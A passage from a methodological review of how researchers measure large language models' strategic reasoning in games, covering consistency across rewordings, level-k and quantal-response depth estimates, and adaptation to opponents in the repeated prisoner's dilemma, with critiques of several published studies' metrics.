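GPT-3.5's results show that a high consistency score doesn't mean a model plays well. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gave it the highest robustness of the three older models, 0.97, against 0.73 for LLaMa-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4. As a precaution, they had shrunk every deviation from perfect robustness by 30%; without that adjustment, the scores are about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.50, in the same order. But GPT-3.5 was robust mainly because it defected in both stories, and it cooperated in only 19% and 43% of its Harmony games, where cooperating always pays more.

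A model can also make the same mistake each time a game is reworded. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a program in a game where both players got nothing unless they chose the same event. One event gave GPT-4 10 points and the program 7, and the other gave the reverse. The program alternated between the two events, as people often do. GPT-4 always chose the event it preferred, so it matched the program half the time and averaged 5 points a round. It would have averaged 8.5 by alternating too. GPT-4 did the same thing when the researchers changed the order of the options, the letters that labelled them and the units of the payoffs. It also failed to alternate when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project.

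In games with a mixed equilibrium, a good player varies its individual choices but keeps its probabilities consistent across descriptions. When Row's top prize was four or eight times the base, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of Foster's 72 Row prompts, which made it almost perfectly consistent but also almost perfectly predictable. Testers should therefore compare a model's choice probabilities across variants and, separately, with the equilibrium.

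### When a threat depends on the wording

Suppose a government leaves the defence of the disputed island to a model. If the model fights a challenge with probability *f*, the challenger expects 3 − 8*f* and, as before, should stay away when *f* is above 3/8. Suppose also that the model fights in 60% of samples when the word for the challenge in its briefing is "invasion", and in 20% when it is "border dispute". The average is 40%, which is just enough to deter the challenger. But a challenger who knows that the wording will be "border dispute" expects to gain 1.4 and should go ahead. The challenger may also be able to influence that wording by how it phrases its own demand.

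The opposite error, underestimating *f*, is more dangerous. A challenger that has seen the model respond only to mild briefings will estimate *f* at 20% and may challenge when the true figure is 60%. It then expects to gain 1.4 but will lose 1.8 on average. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance also involves an uncertain response, but it deters only if the opponent roughly knows the risk, and here the risk depends on the wording of a briefing the opponent may never see.

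Foster leaves open whether opponents would learn to exploit such patterns in practice. A tester can still report *f* for every description of the crisis and check whether it stays on the same side of 3/8. A model that concedes under every description would also pass, even though its threats would not deter anyone.

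## Estimating how far a model reasons about its opponent in one-shot games

Exploitability and TMGBench's accuracy rate both compare a model's answer with the equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the other players also use their equilibrium strategies, and real opponents often don't. Some testers therefore estimate how many steps of "they expect me to expect" reasoning a model goes through before it chooses.

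### When the equilibrium loses

In the guessing game, also known as the beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guessed at random, they would average about 50, so the best guess would be about 33. If everyone worked that out, the best guess would be about 22, and each further step of the same reasoning would lower it, to 15, then 10, and eventually toward 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

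In a large group that averages 30, the best guess is about 20, and a player who guesses 0 will probably lose. A working draft by Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts people's first guesses higher, near 37, which makes the best guess about 25. Teo also cites a study in which frontier models guessed around 18. Against people, 18 is too low but much better than 0. A test that scored distance from the equilibrium would still rank 0 first.

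The number of players also matters. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt with only two players. Two thirds of the average of two guesses is always closer to the lower one, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never do worse than another guess. A model can get this version right without predicting what its opponent will guess.

### Counting the steps

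Level-k models assign each player a depth of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and modellers usually assume that it picks at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive-hierarchy model, each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Modellers usually assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its mean, τ. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) calls the Poisson version the one with the most empirical support.

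With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks 40% of its opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7.

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A guess of 22.5 is thus close to level 2 in one model and level 4 in the other. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* puts most people at level 1 or 2, but readers can interpret that result only if they know which model it is based on.

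The estimated depth also depends on the assumed starting point. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) describes how to infer reasoning depth from players' written arguments instead of their guesses. In one example, a player expects naive players to say 60 and others to respond with 40, so the player suggests two thirds of 40, or 27. This is level-2 reasoning, but a tester who assumed a starting point of 50 would place 27 between levels 1 and 2.

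### Allowing for mistakes

Level-k players never slip, so one odd choice would refute the model. Logit quantal response allows for mistakes by making better actions more likely without making them certain. The probability of choosing action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)), summed over all available actions *b*,

where *U* is an action's expected payoff and λ measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player almost always picks the best one. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of such noisy strategies in which each player responds to the others' actual noise.

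Suppose two actions pay 3 and 1. The player chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)), which is 73% at λ = 0.5 and 88% at λ = 1. If the payoffs double to 6 and 2, λ = 0.5 gives 88%. A player who picks the better action 88% of the time in both games therefore has a λ of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, though the player is no less rational in the second.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all payoffs by *s* divides the fitted λ by *s*. One way to correct for this is to multiply λ by the typical payoff gap between the best and worst action. In the example, this gives 2 in both cases (1 × 2 and 0.5 × 4). Sampling temperature also affects λ, and rescaling payoffs doesn't remove that effect, so λ values are comparable only between models sampled in the same way.

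### Twenty-two models in thirteen games

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) combines depth and noise in one model, truncated quantal response. Levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and a level-*k* player has λ = γ*k*, so level 0 picks at random and deeper players make fewer mistakes. For each game, the researchers chose the τ and γ that made a language model's choices most likely. They report τ as the depth of reasoning and use γ to absorb features of the game, which should include its payoff units.

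They ran each game 30 times at a temperature of 1. The basic prompt asked for a choice without written reasoning. The table shows τ for six of the models. In the last column, chance determines which of two payoff tables applies.

| Model | Competitive game | Same game, payoffs roughly doubled | Prisoner's dilemma | Two possible tables, 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 0.14 | 4.23 |
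| o3-mini | 1.31 | 2.09 | 3.35 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.72 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 1.94 | 1.67 | 1.97 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.60 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 0.41 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.43 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 1.19 |

Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest τ in seven of the 13 games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. All three are reasoning models from late 2024 or early 2025. But the rankings change so much between games that an overall ranking means little. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, for example, a 3-billion-parameter Granite model scored highest (3.90).

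Doubling the payoffs should change γ but not the reasoning depth τ, yet τ fell by more than half for QwQ and to zero for Granite. Either these models react to the size of the numbers, or 30 runs are too few for a stable estimate.

Top scores in the last column don't necessarily show that a model reasoned about its opponent. The first action is dominant in both possible payoff tables, so a model can earn the top score by always picking it. Six models share exactly the same top score, 4.23, which suggests that the fitting procedure had reached a limit and that the number isn't a measured depth of reasoning.

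Defection is also dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but a low τ is ambiguous there. Every level in the fitted model defects at least half the time, so a language model that always cooperated would get a τ of zero, the same as one that flipped a coin. o1's τ of 0.14 could reflect either a tendency to cooperate or erratic play.

A more basic problem is that a symmetric game with two actions yields only one number, the share of choices that go to a given action, while the fit has two unknowns, τ and γ. If a model defects 90% of the time with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, τ = 1.6 fits exactly when everyone above level 0 plays without error. With cognitive-hierarchy beliefs, τ = 4 fits just as well when γ is about 0.57. A tester can't determine from the choices which of these depths is right.

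### What prompts and personas change

Asking for a chain of thought had no consistent effect on τ. In the basic competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. Jia and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly when τ is already low. Noise in the estimates alone would produce this pattern, since a model with an unusually low first score will tend to get a higher second one.

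The researchers also told models to consider how a person of a given age, sex, religion and so on would decide. They report, for instance, that GPT-4o's τ was 0.27 higher with a female persona than with a male one. However, they tested 22 features on 22 models, so chance alone would make about 24 of the 484 effects significant at the 5% level. They mark about 30 as significant in their tables. They also say in the abstract that Gemma reasons more deeply when given a heterosexual persona, but none of the three relevant differences is significant at that level. The data are better suited to picking hypotheses for a new test than to showing which personas matter.

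Seventeen model settings scored higher than human players on one 3×3 game from a 1994 experiment. Under the level-k rule, if level 0 plays at random, a level-1 player picks the third action, a level-2 player picks the second, and a level-3 player picks the third. Because levels 1 and 3 pick the same action, a high score on this game can't distinguish one step of reasoning from three.

### CHBench

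Liu, Du and colleagues (*CHBench*, 2025) wanted a measure of reasoning that didn't depend on winnings, because a better reasoner can earn less. In their example, a game resembling Chicken, one player flips a coin to choose its move, and the other predicts this strategy perfectly and best responds. The coin-flipper's payoff averages 3 and the better reasoner's 0.5.

Six language models played each other in 15 games, 11 of them randomly generated, for 30 rounds each. Two statistical models with levels 0 to 3 were fitted to their choices. The level-k version estimates the share of choices at each level and an error rate, and the Poisson version estimates only the Poisson parameter. In the "chat" condition, each player first discussed the game with an advisor, which was another copy of the same language model. In the "memory" condition, each player saw the results of earlier rounds. The table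 gives the mean fitted level.

| Model | Level-k: basic | Level-k: chat | Level-k: memory | Poisson: basic | Poisson: chat | Poisson: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
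| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.14 |

GPT-4o and Gemini did well in both versions, while Llama came first in one and a distant third in the other. Memory of earlier rounds raised every model's reasoning level, but the models may have been learning across rounds instead of reasoning more deeply about a single one.

Chat lowered the estimated reasoning level of five of the six models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it degrades strategic reasoning. But the average payoff across all pairings rose from 2.15 to 2.41. Liu and colleagues also suggest that chat made the models more cooperative. If so, the lower levels may reflect a change in the models' goals that raised their payoffs.

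A model's estimated level depends on how many levels the researchers allow. Using the same choices by GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues estimated its mean in the Poisson version as 0.64, 1.25 and 1.90 when they allowed three, four and five levels. They warn against comparing means across these settings. They also treat it as a sign of robustness that each model's level stayed stable against different opponents, but the prompt in the basic condition contained nothing about the opponent, so the model had no information with which to adjust.

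### Games in which each depth has its own move

A player's choice can reveal its depth of reasoning only if players at each level choose differently. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) formalize this requirement in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* and show how an earlier test violated it. In that test, two players claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to claim the remaining items, so a level-1 player claims what a level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player.

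The 11–20 money request game meets the requirement more easily. Each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, and so on. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) also favours it over the guessing game because models are less likely to have memorised it. Zhang and Sarkar changed the range of requests to 50–70 and gave the largest bonus for undercutting by two, so the requests by level run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.

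The study tested four models from 2026 on this game and three others, in two ways. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the exact best response in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41–54% but was within one level in at least 91%. It worked out each best response correctly but stopped a step early when the target was deeper than level 4. The prompts switched at about that level from describing the opponent in words to giving its level as a number, so Claude may have counted levels differently from the researchers.

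In the second test, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. With the least noisy histories, accuracy was 81–91% in the altered 11–20 game, but it fell to 10–18% in an all-pay auction and below 3% in a game where two players demand shares of a fixed sum. Following a stated chain of reasoning to its tenth step is evidently easier for these models than inferring an opponent's level from its moves, which is closer to what a government must do to judge another's resolve.

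### Summary or explanation

A fitted depth summarises choices. For a group of people, τ summarises individuals who reason to different depths, whereas for a language model it summarises repeated samples from one system, and much of their spread may come from the temperature setting. Teo found that such settings in Qwen 2.5 models could partly reproduce the spread of human choices but not the strategic process behind it.

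To check whether an estimated depth does more than summarize the choices it was fitted to, a tester can fit it on some games and use it to predict choices in others. In the guessing game, changing the multiplier is enough. A model that guesses 22 when the multiplier is two thirds looks like level 2, so it should guess 32 at 0.8 and about 12 at 0.5. If it still guesses 22, it is probably repeating a familiar answer. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) has suitable items, which present the game as forecasts of, for example, a streaming show's ratings and vary the multiplier and prize.

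Changing the payoffs can also help distinguish the two explanations of 90% defection. If all payoffs double, the explanation based on shallow, error-free reasoning still predicts 90%, while the one based on deeper, noisier reasoning predicts about 97%. Over 30 runs, these rates give about 27 and 29 defections, so a tester would need well over 100 runs to tell the explanations apart.

The fitted model should also predict choices in the new games better than simple baselines, such as equilibrium play or a fixed habit. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a constant bluffing rate for each language model predicted unseen choices at least as well as quantal response did.

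## Measuring adaptation to an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Zhang and Sarkar's models were better at responding to a habit that the prompt described than at inferring one from an opponent's past moves. The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests that inference during play, since each move earns points, reveals something about the opponent and may change what the opponent does next. A model adapts to its opponent when it shifts its play towards a best response as this evidence arrives. Testers can easily mistake a model that always defects for one that adapts, because constant defection is the best response to many of the opponents they use.

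### How long the future has to be

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an opponent who answers one defection by defecting for good, cooperation pays only if the chance of another round, *d*, is at least 1/2. The same comparison works for any payoffs. Call the temptation *T*, the reward *R* and the punishment *P*. Cooperating throughout brings *R*/(1 − *d*), and defecting throughout brings *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when

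*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

which is 2/4 here. In the language of deterrence, the threshold marks the point at which future punishment outweighs a gain today.

Against a more forgiving opponent, steady cooperation is the best plan only if future rounds count for more. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so its punishment stops once the other player cooperates again. A player can therefore alternate between defecting and cooperating. This gives 5 every second round, for a total of 5/(1 − *d*²), which is more than steady cooperation gives unless *d* is at least 2/3. At *d* = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8. A tester who applied the 1/2 threshold to tit-for-tat would mark alternation as a mistake here, although it is the best of the three plans.

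Defecting in every round is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last, but it scores poorly against tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while constant defection earns 14. A tester can compare a model's play with the equilibrium or with the best response to its actual opponent, but only the second comparison measures adaptation.

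### Setting up the game

A tester can announce the last round, draw the ending at random, or keep it hidden. Announcing the last round shows whether a model looks ahead, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, instead gave each match a stated probability of ending after every round, which lets a tester set *d* above or below the threshold.

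If a prompt states the probability that the game will continue after each round, the experiment should use that probability. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube told a model that this probability was 70%, but always played 30 rounds. At that probability, only about one game in 31,000 would last that long, so by round 25 a careful player has good reason to distrust the prompt.

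Short games can end before a slow learner adapts to its opponent. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran 100-round games and repeated each one 100 times. Against a program that always defected, Llama 2 took about 5 to 10 rounds to settle into defection. But with the whole history in the prompt, it drifted back to full cooperation after about round 50, although its opponent had never cooperated. It kept defecting when the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. The other two models, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, weren't affected. A short window also hides information, since after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as a program that always defects.

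The choice of opponents determines what the test can detect. If an opponent's moves don't depend on the model's, defection is always the best response. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.2, against tit-for-tat, a random player, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Against all but tit-for-tat, a model does best by always defecting, so it doesn't need to adapt to its opponent. The code also counts unreadable replies as defections (discussed in a later section).

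Testers also differ in what they tell the model. Payne and Alloui-Cros told it to maximise its total score. Affonso's sample prompt, like Foster's, sets no such goal. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions blue and yellow to hide the name of the game, but it also tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, so a weak result could come from the model playing that role. As a useful control, the study compares a condition in which the opponent stays the same with one in which the opponent changes across rounds and the model gets no history for it. An adaptive model should cooperate less in the second condition, because the next opponent will not reward its cooperation. Other testers show the model its opponent's program, so it does not have to infer the opponent's strategy.

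Before interpreting these results, a tester should check that the model can follow the game. Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the payoffs, the moves in particular rounds and the running totals. The models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did much worse on totals until the researchers printed them in the prompt, which suggests that some apparent failures of strategy in older models were caused by errors in addition.

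### Why average payoff misleads

A model that cooperates in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator earns 30 points, the lowest possible score in that match, when always defecting would have earned 50. It also earns 30 against tit-for-tat, but there that score is close to the maximum.

A fairer score rescales the payoff for each opponent:

(payoff − worst possible)/(best possible − worst possible).

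The table applies this to three simple strategies in a ten-round game. The "grim" opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every remaining round. The figures for the random opponent are averages.

| Opponent | Worst | Best | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 30 (0.00) | 50 (1.00) | 30 (0.00) |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 0 (0.00) | 10 (1.00) | 9 (0.90) |
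| Random, 50–50 | 15 | 30 | 15 (0.00) | 30 (1.00) | 21.75 (0.45) |
| Tit-for-tat | 13 | 32 | 30 (0.89) | 14 (0.05) | 30 (0.89) |
| Grim | 5 | 32 | 30 (0.93) | 14 (0.33) | 30 (0.93) |

Averaging the rescaled scores across all five opponents brings the problem back. Constant defection averages 0.68 and tit-for-tat 0.63, because three of the opponents reward defection. Reporting one average for those three and another for the two that reward cooperation is better. Constant defection then scores 1.00 against the first group and 0.19 against the second, while tit-for-tat scores 0.45 and 0.91. An adaptive model should do well against both groups.

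No player can score 1 against every opponent. A player that has seen only cooperation has to defect to find out whether its opponent is an unconditional cooperator or a grim trigger player, and a grim trigger player will then defect for the rest of the game. So a model that keeps cooperating with an unconditional cooperator may be prudent. Testers can set a realistic ceiling by computing the best score for a player that knows the list of possible opponents but not which one it faces.

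Average payoff is a better measure than the number of matches won. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply, yet it won Axelrod's tournaments by scoring reasonably well against nearly every strategy.

Payoffs also don't show how a model reacts to the previous round, so Payne and Alloui-Cros calculate how often it cooperates after each of that round's four possible outcomes. In the headings below, the model's own move comes first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

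| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. Tit-for-tat and grim differ only after DC, a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated. To tell a forgiving model from an unforgiving one, a tester therefore needs opponents that defect and then return to cooperation.

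These rates describe a model's style of play but don't show whether that style changes in response to an opponent. To measure adaptation, testers should calculate the rates separately for each opponent and compare early rounds with late ones. They can also measure how long the model takes to respond when an opponent changes strategy mid-game. For example, if the opponent switches from tit-for-tat to constant defection at round 20, testers can count the rounds until the model defects steadily.

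### What the early studies measured

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. After the first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. They fairly call this unforgiving, but it was also the best way to play, because the program couldn't retaliate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperated first and then always defected would get 45 points against this program, while tit-for-tat would get 29. Akata and colleagues also point out that defection is the equilibrium when the number of rounds is known.

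In variations on the experiment, GPT-4 defected in every round when told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3.

GPT-4 did lose points through rigidity in the Battle of the Sexes, a game of choosing a shared event, when it failed to alternate with a program. Yet when asked to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. When the prompt asked for a prediction before each move, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 6. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that the published version of the study covers six families of models and calls this method Social Chain-of-Thought. A test that records only moves would not show whether a model failed to predict its opponent or failed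 to act on its prediction.

Fontana and colleagues tested the models against random opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability α, from 0 to 1. Llama 2 mostly defected when α was low and switched to cooperation once α passed about 0.6 or 0.7. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time at every α below 1 and almost always at α = 1.

Defection is the best response to a random opponent at every α, because nothing a player does affects the opponent's later moves. The rising curves therefore don't show good adaptation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move earns on average 1 + α fewer points than defecting, so Llama 2 lost more by matching more cooperative opponents. People may well want this reciprocity in an assistant, but a score for adaptation should count it as a loss. Llama 3 came closest to the best response below α = 1. Its cooperation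 at α = 1 is harder to judge, because the information it had couldn't rule out retaliation.

### Two tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into populations with ten classical strategies. In the standard version, 24 players played 276 matches per phase. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well got more copies and the others fewer. The table shows the percentage of the time that the two newer models cooperated, both overall and right after the opponent had exploited them (CD).

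| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o-mini, all moves | GPT-4o-mini, after CD | Gemini 2.5 Flash, all moves | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 16 | 85 | 3 |
| 25% | 87 | 19 | 77 | 2 |
| 75% | 96 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, *d* is 0.25, well below both thresholds, so defection is the right choice. Gemini switched almost completely to defection. It grew from 2 players in the population to 16, while GPT-4o-mini died out.

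This is good evidence that Gemini used the ending probability. Values of *d* near the threshold would provide a better test, since cooperation can be sustained in both of the other conditions (*d* = 0.75 and 0.9). A model with one rule for long games and another for very short ones would produce the same results.

The researchers' figures don't support their claim that GPT-4o-mini collapsed into unconditional cooperation in the short games, because it retaliated five times out of six after being exploited. Matches lasted only 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves. GPT-4o-mini opened by cooperating, which was a mistake, but its overall cooperation rate could have risen from 87% to 96% without any change in strategy, because it had fewer chances to retaliate.

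Survival in these tournaments is weak evidence of skill. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, every strategy still had its two copies at the end, including the one that moved at random. The update rule rounds to whole players, so a strategy with two copies stays at two unless it scores about 12% above or 13% below the average. The language models ranked between fourth and ninth of twelve strategies by score per move in the six standard tournaments, which is respectable but weaker than the abstract's "highly competitive". The researchers also ran each condition only once, so some of the population changes could be due to luck.

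A larger tournament provides even less evidence about adaptation. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) matched language models with 240 classical strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They repeated each pairing 20 times and report that the models performed at least as well as the best classical strategies. One of their main measures is the number of wins, on which tit-for-tat would do very badly because it never outscores its opponent.

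The paper also switches the opponent's strategy mid-game, which is the right kind of test for adaptation, and runs the same test on ten people. In the results table, the best model recovers in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, which contradicts the introduction's claim that models adapt more slowly than people. "Recovery" is also an odd target when the opponent has switched from cooperation to defection, since the right response is to stop cooperating.

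The payoffs in the table don't fit the rules either. The table lists an average of 4.25 for a model that cooperated 81.4% of the time against fixed strategies. This is impossible if it is a payoff per round, because even an opponent who always cooperated would give such a model only 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the study shouldn't count as evidence on whether people or models adapt faster.

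### Newer models and the last round

Affonso tested models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelling the actions with randomised neutral letters. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some of the results behind those rates, in percent, for the prisoner's dilemma and other cooperation games.

| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | In round 10 |
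|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | below 2.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half the time up to round 9, then never in round 10. Against tit-for-tat or a grim opponent, the best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Claude cooperated in the last round, which gave up 2 points whenever the opponent cooperated too. Over a whole game with tit-for-tat, that means scoring 30 points instead of 32, a difference that would barely show in an average payoff.

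The overall cooperation rates are not fully comparable because the models faced different opponents. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The other 16 also played each other. A player with Claude's two response rates would cooperate 49% of the time if its opponents cooperated half the time, and 84% if they cooperated 90% of the time. So part of the gap between the cheaper Claude Haiku models (about 40%) and the larger Claude models (about 70%) may come from differences in their opponents. GPT-5 Nano's refusal to cooperate is harder to attribute to its opponents, because it defected even after they had cooperated.

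Affonso also sorts the models into "strict reciprocators", which resemble tit-for-tat, and "grudge-holders", which resemble the grim strategy. He bases this on how often they cooperate immediately after an opponent defects. Tit-for-tat and grim would both score zero on this measure, so it can't distinguish them. GPT-4.1, at 1.5%, counts as a reciprocator, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.8%, as a grudge-holder. Fontana and colleagues' measure of forgiveness is better suited to telling the two strategies apart because it penalises a player for continuing to defect after the opponent resumes cooperating.

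### Inferring the opponent, then acting on it

Most of these studies infer what a model believes about its opponent from its moves or explanations. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured the belief directly in a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They had it play 50 games against each of five programs, cut off its written reasoning at points throughout, and asked it which program it was facing and what it would do. The table shows the share of correct identifications and the average probability of the best move, before any reasoning and after all of it.

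| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning shifted the model from leaning towards cooperation to leaning towards defection, whichever opponent it faced. This shift accounts for most of the table, in which reasoning seems to help against four opponents and hurt against one. Defection is the best response to the first three programs, and constant defection would have scored higher than the model against all three. The model did adapt somewhat to its opponents, defecting with probability 0.65 against tit-for-tat and 0.83 or more against the three programs that never react, but much less than the improved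 scores suggest.

The figure for the grim opponent is misleadingly high. Once the model defected, the opponent retaliated for the rest of the game, so defecting became the model's best move. A score that judges each round separately credits the model for all those later defections and gives almost no weight to the first, which provoked the retaliation. The payoff for the whole game, rescaled as above, would reflect the resulting loss.

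Against tit-for-tat, the model performed worse as the game went on. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, as mutual defections accumulated and it misidentified the opponent as an unconditional defector. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that the visible history can fit several opponents equally well. But the model could have tested its belief by cooperating once. With the stated 70% chance that the game continues after each round, the model loses one point by cooperating once if the opponent always defects. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the same move can raise the model's expected total from 3.3 to 6.9 points, even if the model defects again while waiting to see the reply. Cooperating once is therefore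 worthwhile if the model thinks there is at least a 22% chance that it faces tit-for-tat. A good test of adaptation should record whether models try such experiments, because a player can't escape mutual defection just by observing.

### Strategic intelligence, recall or habit

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their results show strategic reasoning rather than memorisation. They point out that the models faced new opponents and uncertain endings, that models trained on the same literature played in distinct styles, and that the models' written explanations matched their moves.

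Testing a model against new opponents doesn't rule out recall. The standard lesson from Axelrod's tournaments is to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and then forgive, and it became famous because it works against strangers. A model can apply it without working anything out. In the coded sample of explanations from the 75% tournament, Gemini mentions the time horizon and still chooses cooperation only once. There it praises tit-for-tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", which are terms from the literature on Axelrod's tournaments. It also miscalculates the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Cooperation would make sense in a match that long, so Payne and Alloui-Cros reasonably take the error as a sign that the reasoning affected the move, but the same explanation shows that recall supplied much of the reasoning.

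Neutral labels make recall harder, but five of the studies described here use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are nearly as recognisable as the name "prisoner's dilemma".

The argument from style seems to me the weakest, because it supports the opposite conclusion. Players with the same goal, information and opponent have the same best responses. If two models play differently, at least one of them is either adapting badly or pursuing a different goal. A style that persists across opponents and horizons looks more like a trained disposition than adaptation.

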